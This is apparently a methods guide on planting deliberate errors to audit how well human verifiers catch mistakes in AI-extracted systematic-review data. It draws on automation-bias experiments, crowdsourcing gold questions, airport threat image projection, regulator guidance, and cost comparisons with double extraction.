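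When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, however, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost equal numbers from each group. Experience of missed alarms had made them watch only for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern, in which wrong diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly. An exploratory analysis found no sign that they had also become more alert to silent faults.

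In an extraction table, a false "not reported" resembles an alarm that fails to sound, because nothing on the screen prompts the verifier to look further. A wrong number is more like a wrong diagnosis. If the results of the two experiments apply to data extraction, practice on altered digits will do little to help verifiers catch omissions, which are the most common error of many models. Training sets should therefore include every major type of error found in the pilot. The experiment had only about a dozen students in each group, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the gap at the first silent fault is too large to attribute to chance.

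About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that disproved it, much like a reviewer who opens the source and still approves an error. Telling such people to check more often won't help much, but going through a missed error with them might.

The jump between the first and the second silent fault suggests that an average across batches can mislead an auditor. If verifiers learn after the first batch which planted errors they missed, the second batch measures how they check after that experience. In later work, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experience of failures affects later checking more strongly than good experience does. The team should report the first batch's rate separately instead of combining it with later ones. The first batch also gives the best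 available estimate of how well people checked studies before the programme began.

### Why feedback helped crowd workers but not a data manager

Two studies of feedback seem to disagree about whether telling people their mistakes improves their work. In the first, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in a photograph. The researchers scored the work from 0 to 100 by how closely the boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Like searching a paper for adverse events, the task has no obvious end, and workers missed more faces in crowded pictures.

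Workers who were given no tests scored 73.7 on average. Other workers were given one test image for every four ordinary images, at regular intervals. They could not tell which images were tests while working on them, but as soon as they finished one, the screen showed the correct boxes beside their own. They averaged 75.5. In an improved version, workers could also see a running accuracy score, earned bonuses for good work, got another test immediately after failing one, and had to leave after three failures in a row if their average was too low. They averaged 79.3.

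Workers' accuracy declined over time when they took all their tests at the start, but held steady when the tests continued. Hettiachchi and colleagues used 11 tests per 100 images instead of 20 by testing often at first and then only once every 20 images. The decline suggests that, in a review, a training session before the first study is no substitute for planted errors later on.

Part of the improvement may have come from weak workers leaving. Many people quit after a few images once they encountered the tests, and the improved version also removed some by rule. A review team with four verifiers can't improve by losing two of them, so it should expect a smaller gain.

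The second study, *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008), found no gain. It followed one data manager in Greece who typed 730,194 entries from 6,446 questionnaires on cancer screening. After each of four phases, staff elsewhere used electronic filters to search the data for suspicious values and compared 200 randomly chosen records with the paper forms. A colleague then went through the confirmed mistakes with the data manager, who could not begin the next phase until they had corrected them all. The share of mistakes did not change significantly from phase to phase (p = 0.66), and if anything it rose slightly.

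Differences in the timing of feedback and the kind of mistake could explain the conflict. The crowd workers saw their mistakes within seconds, while the data manager typed between about 107,000 and 326,000 entries before hearing about any. The data manager was also making typing slips, and learning that you once typed 54 for 45 does not tell you how to avoid the next slip. Learning that you overlooked a small face in the background does tell you where to look. Verifiers make both kinds of mistake. A verifier who learns that adverse events are often in a supplement can start checking there, but one who misread a digit late in the day can only try to be more careful.

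The study by Mauri and colleagues is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. It tested one person, and nobody did the same work without the controls, so fatigue or harder questionnaires could have cancelled out an improvement. There were few mistakes despite the huge number of entries. The error rate in the third phase was 1.06 times that in the first, but judging by the reported p-value, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. One data manager's record can't support the researchers' conclusion that such controls are "an avoidable cost". The study also tested someone entering data rather than a verifier, and it used natural errors, so it doesn't show whether planted errors keep verifiers alert.

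Mistakes were more common near the end of the form than near the beginning, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. In the random checks of the first phase, the error rates were 3.6% and 0.6%, respectively. A team whose verifiers always check the same 40 fields in the same order could vary the order between studies, or at least put the main outcomes first.

### How people learn to recognise tests

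Anyone who knows that some items are tests has a reason to find out which ones. On crowdsourcing sites, employers mix questions with known answers (gold questions) into paid work and reject people who get too many wrong. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers could defeat this check by comparing the questions they receive. Good test questions are expensive to write, so employers reuse a small set, and if enough workers compare, the questions that keep recurring are probably the tests. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) still lists collusion as a weakness of the method, but also gives evidence that rewards tied to such questions can make workers more accurate.

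Checco and colleagues replayed the logs of two real jobs to simulate colluding workers who answered only the questions that seemed likely to be tests. These workers stayed above the 70% accuracy that the employer required. In one job they needed only about a fifth of the original time under favourable conditions, and in the other about half. Using more test questions made this strategy harder, but raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of the job.

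Real people behaved better than the simulated ones. The researchers recruited 244 workers to decide whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw a coloured marker on every test question. These workers spent more time on the marked questions but did not neglect the others. Their accuracy on unmarked questions was 89%, compared with 66% in a group without markers. The researchers suggest that workers felt less stress once they knew which questions were tests.

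That explanation is possible, but the 66% looks low, since workers in a pilot averaged about 90% on the unmarked questions. A poor control group may account for much of the gap. The workers also knew that the researchers had supplied the markers, so they may have guessed that somebody would notice if they skipped the unmarked questions. In a third group, the markers missed a third of the tests, and those workers took as long and did as well as the group with no markers. People who can't trust their guesses about where the tests are have little choice but to treat every item alike, which is a good reason to keep the positions secret even when everyone knows about the programme.

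The pooling trick would work on a reusable test set but not on errors planted in live data, because each of those appears in a single cell and then disappears. With a reusable set, new verifiers may ask colleagues what came up, so a team should replace some of the items each time and never give the same person the same set twice.

In an audit of live data, verifiers may start hunting for planted errors instead of checking the data, sometimes without meaning to. A verifier who has learned that last month's errors were all swapped treatment arms can compare the arms in every study and glance at the rest. The detection rate will look excellent, but the verifier will miss the AI's other mistakes. Varying the types of planted error from batch to batch, within the proportions found in the pilot, makes this strategy less effective.

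Some reviewers also respond by flagging more values, especially if the team counts only missed errors. The auditor should show reviewers both their miss rate and their false-alarm rate, so they can see how often they flag correct values.

The most damaging response is to stop checking after finding as many errors as were supposedly planted. In the running example, 2,000 values contain 40 planted and 80 natural errors, and careful verifiers would catch 75% of each, or 90 in all. Suppose someone tells them that there are 40 planted errors, and they approve the rest of the table unread once they have found 40 mistakes. They can't tell the two kinds apart, so they stop after about 44% of the table, having found roughly 13 planted errors and 27 natural ones. This leaves 53 natural errors in the table instead of 20.

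The audit would measure this fairly accurately, as a detection rate of about 33%, but the audit itself would have caused the problem. A team should therefore never announce how many errors it has planted, even in an announced test set. Nor should it announce a rate such as "one in every 50 values", because verifiers can work out the number from it. Some batches should contain no planted errors, so that finding none is a believable result.

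### Phishing tests and the Linux patches

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, and record who clicks. Most staff know that such tests happen, but some tests have still caused anger. In September 2020 the newspaper company Tribune Publishing, which had cut pay that year, sent its employees a test email promising bonuses of up to $10,000. In December the internet company GoDaddy promised its staff a holiday bonus of $650, then told those who responded that they had failed a security test. Both companies apologised.

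Employees in the phishing cases objected mainly to the lure. The companies had played on their hopes of money in a hard year and then treated that hope as a failing. A planted wrong sample size doesn't exploit anyone's hopes, so an extraction audit is less likely to cause resentment. It still could if the auditor invented a message from a colleague to make a planted value believable, or read out scores at a team meeting. The phishing cases also show that general notice is not enough to protect trust, because people can accept the idea of tests and still resent how one was carried out.

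Monitoring may do some harm even when nobody is tricked. Checco and colleagues cite research linking electronic surveillance at work to lower trust in management and worse relations between staff and managers. These are correlations, and distrustful managers may monitor more. Checco and colleagues also point out that an answer to a test question can matter far more to a crowd worker than an ordinary answer, because getting it wrong can mean losing the payment and future jobs. A verifier whose contract depended on their score on ten planted errors would be in a similar position, and that score would be mostly noise because the sample is so small.

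In the best-known case of planting errors without consent, University of Minnesota researchers in 2020 sent small patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced new weaknesses. The researchers used false names because they wanted to know whether reviewers would notice these weaknesses. They said they stopped each flawed patch before it entered the code.

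The maintainers, many of them short of time, were furious when they learned what had happened. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, banned contributions from the university. Volunteers then had to re-review more than 400 earlier patches from its staff and students, most of which were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

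In their apology, the researchers said they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been looking for bad patches. That worry was reasonable, but they could have asked the project's leaders to agree to a test at an unspecified time over the following year, with somebody inside the project holding the list of flawed patches. Reviewers who handle thousands of patches can't stay on special alert for a year. The project would also have known which patches to remove, and nobody would have had to wonder about the other 400 patches.

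### Consent to the programme, secrecy about the timing

The objection to deception is stronger in a small review team than in a large company. The auditor may share an office with the verifiers, and they will all be co-authors of the same paper, relying on each other's word about data they have not checked themselves. A verifier who discovers that a colleague has been feeding them false values may reasonably ask what else in the shared folder is false. They will also have spent unpaid evenings correcting deliberate mistakes. If the audit ends the collaboration, a small improvement in the data does not justify it.

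Most of the concern about deception can be addressed by getting everyone's general consent before the review begins. They agree that the auditor may plant errors, and only the timing and positions stay secret. The audit loses some realism because verifiers may be more careful than if they suspected nothing. The mammogram and warning experiments suggest that this loss is modest, though neither involved data extraction. A team could estimate the effect without deceiving anyone by comparing source-opening logs and checking times from before and after the notice.

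A doctoral student who works as a verifier is less free to refuse an audit when their supervisor has approved the plan. The team can let verifiers opt out without giving a reason, for example by switching their studies to independent double extraction. This also protects the data, because a refusal then leads to a stronger check instead of no check.

The notice itself can be short. It should tell verifiers:

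- that some of the AI's values may contain planted errors at any time until the review ends
- who plants them, and that the auditor will remove every one before analysis
- roughly how much extra time this may cost them, but not how many errors to expect
- who will see the results and what the team will do with them
- how to report a value that they think is planted.

A warning given at the start should be repeated from time to time. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions in the second half of the assisted task than in the first, whether or not they had read the warning.

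Verifiers should get feedback as soon as the auditor has locked a batch and restored the original values. Waiting until the end of the review would keep later batches closer to ordinary work, but people would keep repeating mistakes that one conversation could fix. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that showing people the answers also lets them object when the answer key is wrong. With hidden tests, a verifier who was right would get a lower score and never learn why.

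Teams should use the results to change the process, for example by rewriting a field's definition, adding a second check for omissions or shortening the batches. Individual scores can go only to the verifier concerned, while the rest of the team sees pooled figures. Crowdsourcing research gives no strong reason to add threats. Hettiachchi and colleagues found no significant difference between warning workers that they might lose future tasks (75.5) and paying them a bonus (74.7). Their best version combined rewards and exclusion, but it also gave people more feedback, so we can't tell which part helped.

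Confidentiality needs one exception, which the team should state in advance. If a verifier misses nearly all the easy errors, somebody must recheck that person's studies, and in a team of four everyone will know whose they are. Presenting this as a rule about the data that applies to anyone is more honest than promising complete confidentiality. The Houston programme that Hundl and colleagues describe likewise treats its mock cases as a test of the laboratory's whole quality system, from the way evidence arrives to the final report. In a review, such a test would cover the form, the instructions and the workload as well as the verifier.

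An internal audit may count as routine quality control under an institution's rules. Once the team plans to publish the detection rates as research, the verifiers are also research participants, and the team should ask an ethics committee before planting any errors. If it asks afterwards, the committee can only decide whether the team may use the data it has already collected. The Minnesota case shows that a favourable ruling is not enough if the people being tested have never agreed. Readers can also easily identify "verifier C" in a paper with four authors, so the team could publish only pooled results or combine them with those of other reviews.

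## Whether review teams should run these audits routinely

A few searches of preprints, the medical archive PubMed Central and the wider web in late 2026 found no published seeded-error audit of human verifiers in a real systematic review, so a team starting one now apparently has no published example to follow. The searches could have missed a short methods note, and some team may have run an audit without writing it up.

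The studies closest to these audits test AI models instead of human checkers. Stewart-Evans and colleagues planted errors in a real review's table and asked Claude to find them. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes a plan to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 can find its own errors, but includes no such test for the human verifiers. Few studies have examined even ordinary human extraction. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review based on searches in December 2016, found only one study that compared extraction methods and none on training reviewers.

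The evidence on routinely planting test items comes from other fields. Houston's crime laboratory has used mock cases since 2015, and airports have planted false threats for at least 20 years, on a much larger scale.

### How airports plant false threats

Airport security officers search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, and hardly ever see a real one. Threat image projection is software that adds stored pictures of such items to the images. Buser (2023) reports in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the software usually adds them to 1% to 4% of bags. The US Transportation Security Administration uses the system to keep officers attentive, evaluate them individually and shape their training, according to its archived page *Threat Image Projection*.

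For cabin baggage, it works like this:

1. The software picks a threat at random from its library and merges it with the image of a real passenger's bag, in a random position.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was a projection.
3. If it was, the software removes it and the screener examines the real bag again. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
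4. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message reports the miss.
5. The software records the hit or miss under the screener's login.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also describes a version for checked baggage. Checked-baggage screeners often work away from the passengers, so the software can show them complete images of invented bags. Half of the invented bags in the study were harmless, so the study could measure a proper false-alarm rate. The cabin-baggage system can't provide one, because an alarm on a passenger's bag may be a genuine find.

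The scores have consequences. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass an image test before they go back to the X-ray screen, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

### How reliable and valid the scores are

A score is reliable if a second measurement would put people in much the same order. Researchers can estimate this by splitting each screener's results into two halves and correlating the halves across screeners. A reliability of 0 means the differences between scores are pure noise, and 1 means there is no noise.

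Hofer and Schwaninger's results for cabin baggage screeners were unreliable. Among 333 screeners, the correlation between results on odd and even days was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, it was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with 16. The cabin screeners caught nearly all the projected threats, so their results differed little from one another. The checked-baggage images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, which removed another source of noise.

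Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, had far more data for cabin baggage, from about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. In the first half-year, each screener had to be shown 93 threats for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is usually considered enough for a rough first indication, and 159 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person. By the last half-year these numbers had roughly doubled, to 189 and 324, because the average hit rate had risen and screeners' scores had bunched near the top.

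Reliability grew with the number of threats almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of threats divided by the old number. The formula also works for reductions. Going from 93 threats to ten makes k about 0.11 and lowers the reliability from 0.7 to 0.2. If verifiers differ from one another about as much as these screeners did, four-fifths of the variation in their scores on ten planted errors would be noise. Verifiers may differ more, since airports select, train and certify their screeners, but ten errors would still be too few to judge an individual verifier well.

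The score is valid if it reflects how well screeners find real threats. Attackers are too rare for researchers to measure this directly, so Buser and colleagues used covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding it, roughly the difference between detection rates of 79% and 85%. An earlier study of the same relationship found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

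This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, although it compares one kind of planted threat with another. Screeners also caught a larger share of projected threats than of smuggled items, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch less than 90% of real ones. Similarly, a seeded-error audit whose planted errors are somewhat too easy could still show which batches were checked badly, or whether checking is getting worse, but it would overstate everyone's accuracy.

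### What screeners think of the images

Some of the false threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. By these ratings, 34% of the images had a visible fault, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

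A screener who learns to spot these faults could score well without looking for weapons. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 other screeners viewed the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, but this had little effect overall. Without such images, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

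These researchers asked screeners about the pictures but not about whether they accepted the tests. Bassetti (2017), in *Airport security contradictions*, studied working life more broadly through two years of observation and interviews at an Italian airport. She describes how a change to threat image projection there had unplanned side effects that may increase workers' resistance. A review team might meet the same problem if it turned a voluntary quality check into a performance target without asking the verifiers.

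### From baggage to data tables

Much of the airport routine would suit a review. Screeners know that the programme exists but not which bags contain a projection, and software inserts and removes the projections. Airports also refresh their images (the airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% a year) and run covert tests as a separate check. A review could get a separate check of this kind by re-extracting a random sample of verified values.

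Review teams cannot test verifiers as often as that airport tested its screeners, who saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. At one planted error per 100 values, a verifier would have to check 34,500 values to see that many, or about 860 studies with 40 fields each.

Planted items are also much easier to remove at an airport, because a projected gun vanishes within seconds and nobody uses the image afterwards. A planted sample size can sit in a table for days while colleagues copy from it.

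Instant feedback could even do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats as projected images may think a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected none. Similarly, if a verifier flags the value 221 as wrong and the software reports that it is not a planted error, the verifier may restore it even though it is one of the AI's own mistakes. Review teams should therefore give feedback only at the end of a batch.

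### What regulators and researchers advise

Two data protection authorities have suggested using something like planted errors, but for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a job, rather than for evidence reviews.

The *Human review* page of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) AI audit toolkit includes "mystery shopping exercises", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means that reviewers receive the misleading information after they object, which would test whether they can be talked out of a correct objection. The ICO more likely meant giving reviewers misleading AI output to see whether they disagree with it, and only this version resembles a seeded-error audit.

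The ICO lists the exercises under "options to consider", so it does not expect every organisation to run them. However, it expects organisations to document a test plan with a sampling method, a sample size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance, and to log every decision a reviewer overrides and the reason.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gave clearer guidance in May 2026. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* includes regular "anomaly injections" to keep operators attentive, and measures how accurately and quickly they respond each time. The tests must not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. For a review, not affecting individuals would mean removing every planted error before the results can reach patients. The EDPS also suggests reporting error detection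 rates to management and periodically testing how operators decide without the automated system.

The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test and does not determine when the law requires human oversight. In an earlier paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS said that oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The joint statement by Cochrane and its partners sets no such standard for verification.

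In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with tests for assessing human oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor can quickly check that an overseer has had training and has a stop button, but the overseer may still miss errors. Testing people on a system and counting the faulty outputs they catch gives real evidence of how well they oversee it. However, testing takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing when its results are unclear.

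Data extraction is an easier case than most of the cases they have in mind. They point out that nobody can fully test for fairness while people disagree about what it means. The number of patients a trial randomised, by contrast, is usually clear from the paper. But a checklist alone will nearly always leave it unclear how well reviewers verified the data.

### The case for and against a routine

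An audit shows a team how often its own verifiers catch errors in its own material. This is most valuable when the team relies on human checking instead of testing the AI's accuracy. Planting errors is also one of the few practical ways to test whether people catch errors that have become rare.

Repeating the audit can show whether performance changes, and there is some reason to expect it to. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that better automated checks reduce an organisation's incentive to keep its people skilled. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. Verifiers who never extract data themselves might similarly become worse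 at finding a number in a badly organised paper.

Gan and Gan recommend planting errors to track such skills where natural errors are too rare, but their example shows that the tests must be large. With 100 wrong and 100 right cases, the 95% margin on sensitivity (d′) is about ±0.5, which is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness but not a gradual decline from one test to the next.

The claim that planted errors keep people attentive has less support. Keeping screeners attentive is a main reason for threat image projection, and the claim fits the prevalence effect, but none of the airport studies above compared screeners who had projections with screeners who did not. The hit rate in Buser and colleagues' data rose over four years, but they can't tell whether screeners got better at finding threats or just learned to recognize the pictures.

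A review organisation would face the same ambiguity if it made the detection rate a target. Verifiers could raise the rate by learning the auditor's habits, or the auditor could plant easier errors. Keeping the rate out of staff appraisals removes much of the temptation, and re-extracting a sample occasionally would show whether the rate still reflected how well verifiers catch real errors.

Contamination threatens the team's reputation more than the accuracy of its data. In the running example, one forgotten planted error would add little to the about 20 natural errors that remain after verification, but readers would find it much harder to forgive because the team had put it there on purpose.

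Small teams have the weakest case for routine audits, because secrecy is hard to maintain and the samples are tiny. Extracting the data twice is a simpler alternative for them.

### What an audit costs compared with extracting twice

Take the running example again: 50 studies with 40 fields each, 80 natural errors among the 2,000 values, and verifiers who catch 75% of them. Suppose that each study takes:

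- 40 minutes to verify
- 80 minutes for a person to extract without seeing the AI's values
- 15 minutes to settle the differences between two sets of values.

These times are invented, but the 40-minute difference between the first two is close to the median saving Gartlehner and colleagues found. However, they had trouble tracking time consistently.

An audit with 40 planted errors might then cost about 23 hours:

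| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 60 candidate errors, at 5 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Having a second person confirm them, at 5 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Confirming 100 unaltered values, at 2 minutes each | 3.3 |
| Planting the errors, restoring the originals and comparing the files | 4.0 |
| Verifiers' time spent correcting 30 planted errors, at 3 minutes each | 1.5 |
| Scoring and feedback | 4.0 |
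| **Total** | **22.8** |

The quickest form of independent double extraction uses the AI as one of the two extractors. It replaces verification and adds 55 minutes per study. We assume that it leaves 10% of the AI's errors in place, that errors are spread evenly over fields and studies, and that doing it for only eight key fields adds 20 minutes per study.

| Method | Extra hours, 50 studies | Extra hours, 400 studies | Natural errors left per 2,000 values |
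|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Verification plus an audit | 23 | 23 | 20, until the team acts on the result |
| Independent extraction of a fifth of the studies, verification of the rest | 9 | 73 | About 18 |
| Independent extraction of eight key fields, verification of the rest | 17 | 133 | About 18 |
| Independent extraction of everything | 46 | 367 | 8 |

The time needed for double extraction grows with the number of studies, while the time needed for an audit depends mainly on the number of planted errors. On these assumptions, an audit takes as much time as independently extracting 25 studies. For smaller reviews, double extraction takes less time than an audit. If a person needs only 60 minutes to extract a study, the break-even point rises to 39 studies.

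A team without a record of its AI's errors also needs a pilot. Having two people extract ten of the papers would add about 22 hours, after subtracting the time saved by not verifying those papers. The total of 45 hours is almost exactly the time needed to extract all 50 studies independently. A first audit is therefore hard to justify for a single review of this size, unless the team will reuse the pilot.

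An audit can save more time than it takes by identifying which entries to recheck. Suppose it shows that verifiers mostly miss false "not reported" entries, which make up 15 of the 20 remaining errors. A second person then spends four minutes searching for each of the 200 values marked "not reported" in the table. If that person finds 60% of the missing values, 11 errors remain after 36 hours of extra work, including the audit. Independent extraction of everything would leave 8 errors but take 46 hours. In a review of 400 studies, the audit and targeted search would take about 130 hours, compared with 367 for independent extraction.

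The 10% figure for independent extraction is the most doubtful assumption. The published error ranges for human extraction suggest a smaller advantage over verification, and the person who resolves disagreements can choose the wrong value. One person plus an AI may not satisfy Cochrane's rule for outcome data either, since it calls for two reviewers. Two people extracting all 50 studies without AI would need 146 hours, compared with 33 for verification.

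A second AI would be cheaper than a second person, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers on 92.4% of data points, and 5.2% of data points were completely false. False values were more likely when the source paper didn't contain the information.

### Choosing by size, stakes and updates

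The cut-offs in this guide follow from the invented times above, so a team should redo the sums with its own.

| Review | Main safeguard | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 25 studies | A person extracts everything without seeing the AI's values | None, except in a short test set for new verifiers |
| 25 to 100 studies, done once | Verify everything, and extract the main outcomes independently | Only if the team has a stock of errors from earlier reviews or can pool results with other teams |
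| More than 100 studies, or a steady stream of reviews | The same | About 40 per round, repeated when the model, the form or the verifiers change |
| High stakes, at any size | Two people extract the main outcomes independently | In the remaining fields, if the review is large enough |
| Living review | Verify each update, and extract new main outcomes independently | A few per update, pooled until there are about 40 |

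A review's stakes should matter more than its size in deciding whether to run an audit. If a guideline panel will use the results to set a drug dose, the team needs correct numbers for the main outcomes more than it needs to know how often its verifiers catch errors. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* likewise recommends concentrating human checks on a risk-based sample, because rechecking everything would cancel the time saved by AI.

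For a living review, the team should start a new pool whenever it changes the AI model, since the old planted errors may not resemble the new model's mistakes. An organisation that runs many reviews is in the best position to audit routinely because it can keep one stock of errors, supply an auditor from outside each team and combine the results.

### What to do after a poor result

Suppose the verifiers in the 50-study review catch 20 of the 40 planted errors (95% interval 35% to 65%) and find 60 natural errors. About 60 natural errors, or 3% of all values, then remain in the table. The team should repair the data before it improves the process.

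**Someone other than the original verifier should recheck the values most likely to be wrong**, starting with the main outcomes and the types of error that the verifiers missed most often. One round may not be enough. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used language models to extract results from papers, then had new annotators check a random sample of 400 examples in each of several rounds. The annotators found that 11% of examples were mislabelled in the first round and 2.5% in the last. They could have missed some, so the true rate at the end may have been higher.

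Review teams should check whether the errors they find share a single cause. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, all 19 wrong values came from one default entry, so the researchers could correct that field throughout the collection. Similarly, a review team that finds an unclear definition should rewrite it and recheck that column in every study.

A team could have verifiers record on the form the page where they found each value, or the sections they searched before accepting "not reported". This takes longer, so it may be worth doing only for important fields. In Buser's four-month field study, screeners' hit rate fell with time only when they had many images to check per minute, so a team may gain more by giving verifiers fewer studies per day than by adding breaks.

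Extracting the key outcomes independently is the safest choice when the analysis is due soon or the cause remains unclear, because it doesn't depend on fixing the verification first.

The EDPS asks organisations to respond to failures by analysing the underlying cause instead of looking for a scapegoat. That is sensible in a review too, since an overall miss rate of 50% is more likely to come from the form, the definitions or the workload than from one careless person. If the misses cluster in one person's studies, somebody should recheck those studies in full.

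After the changes, the team should plant a new set of errors in later batches. If verifiers now catch 30 of 40, the improvement is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 45. A smaller improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the team shouldn't drop a change just because one audit didn't show a clear improvement.

### What to publish

Readers of the review need enough detail to judge the detection rate, which would fit in half a page of a supplement:

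- the AI model, its version and the instructions it received
- the number of planted errors of each type, how the team made them, and who confirmed that they were wrong
- the planting rate and the estimated rate of natural errors
- the number of verifiers, what they knew about the audit, and whether they worked on live data, a copy or a test set
- the detection rate for each type of error, with intervals
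- the false-flag rate, and the number of confirmed correct values behind it
- the number of natural errors found and the estimated number left
- how the team removed the planted errors and checked that none remained
- what the team changed afterwards, including any data it rechecked.

The team should also state what it did not check. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* was released with the original and altered papers and a log of the experiment. It acknowledges that nobody checked all 100 planted errors by hand and that the test did not measure false alarms. A review team can likewise publish its planted values after the audit, but it should hold back any it plans to reuse.
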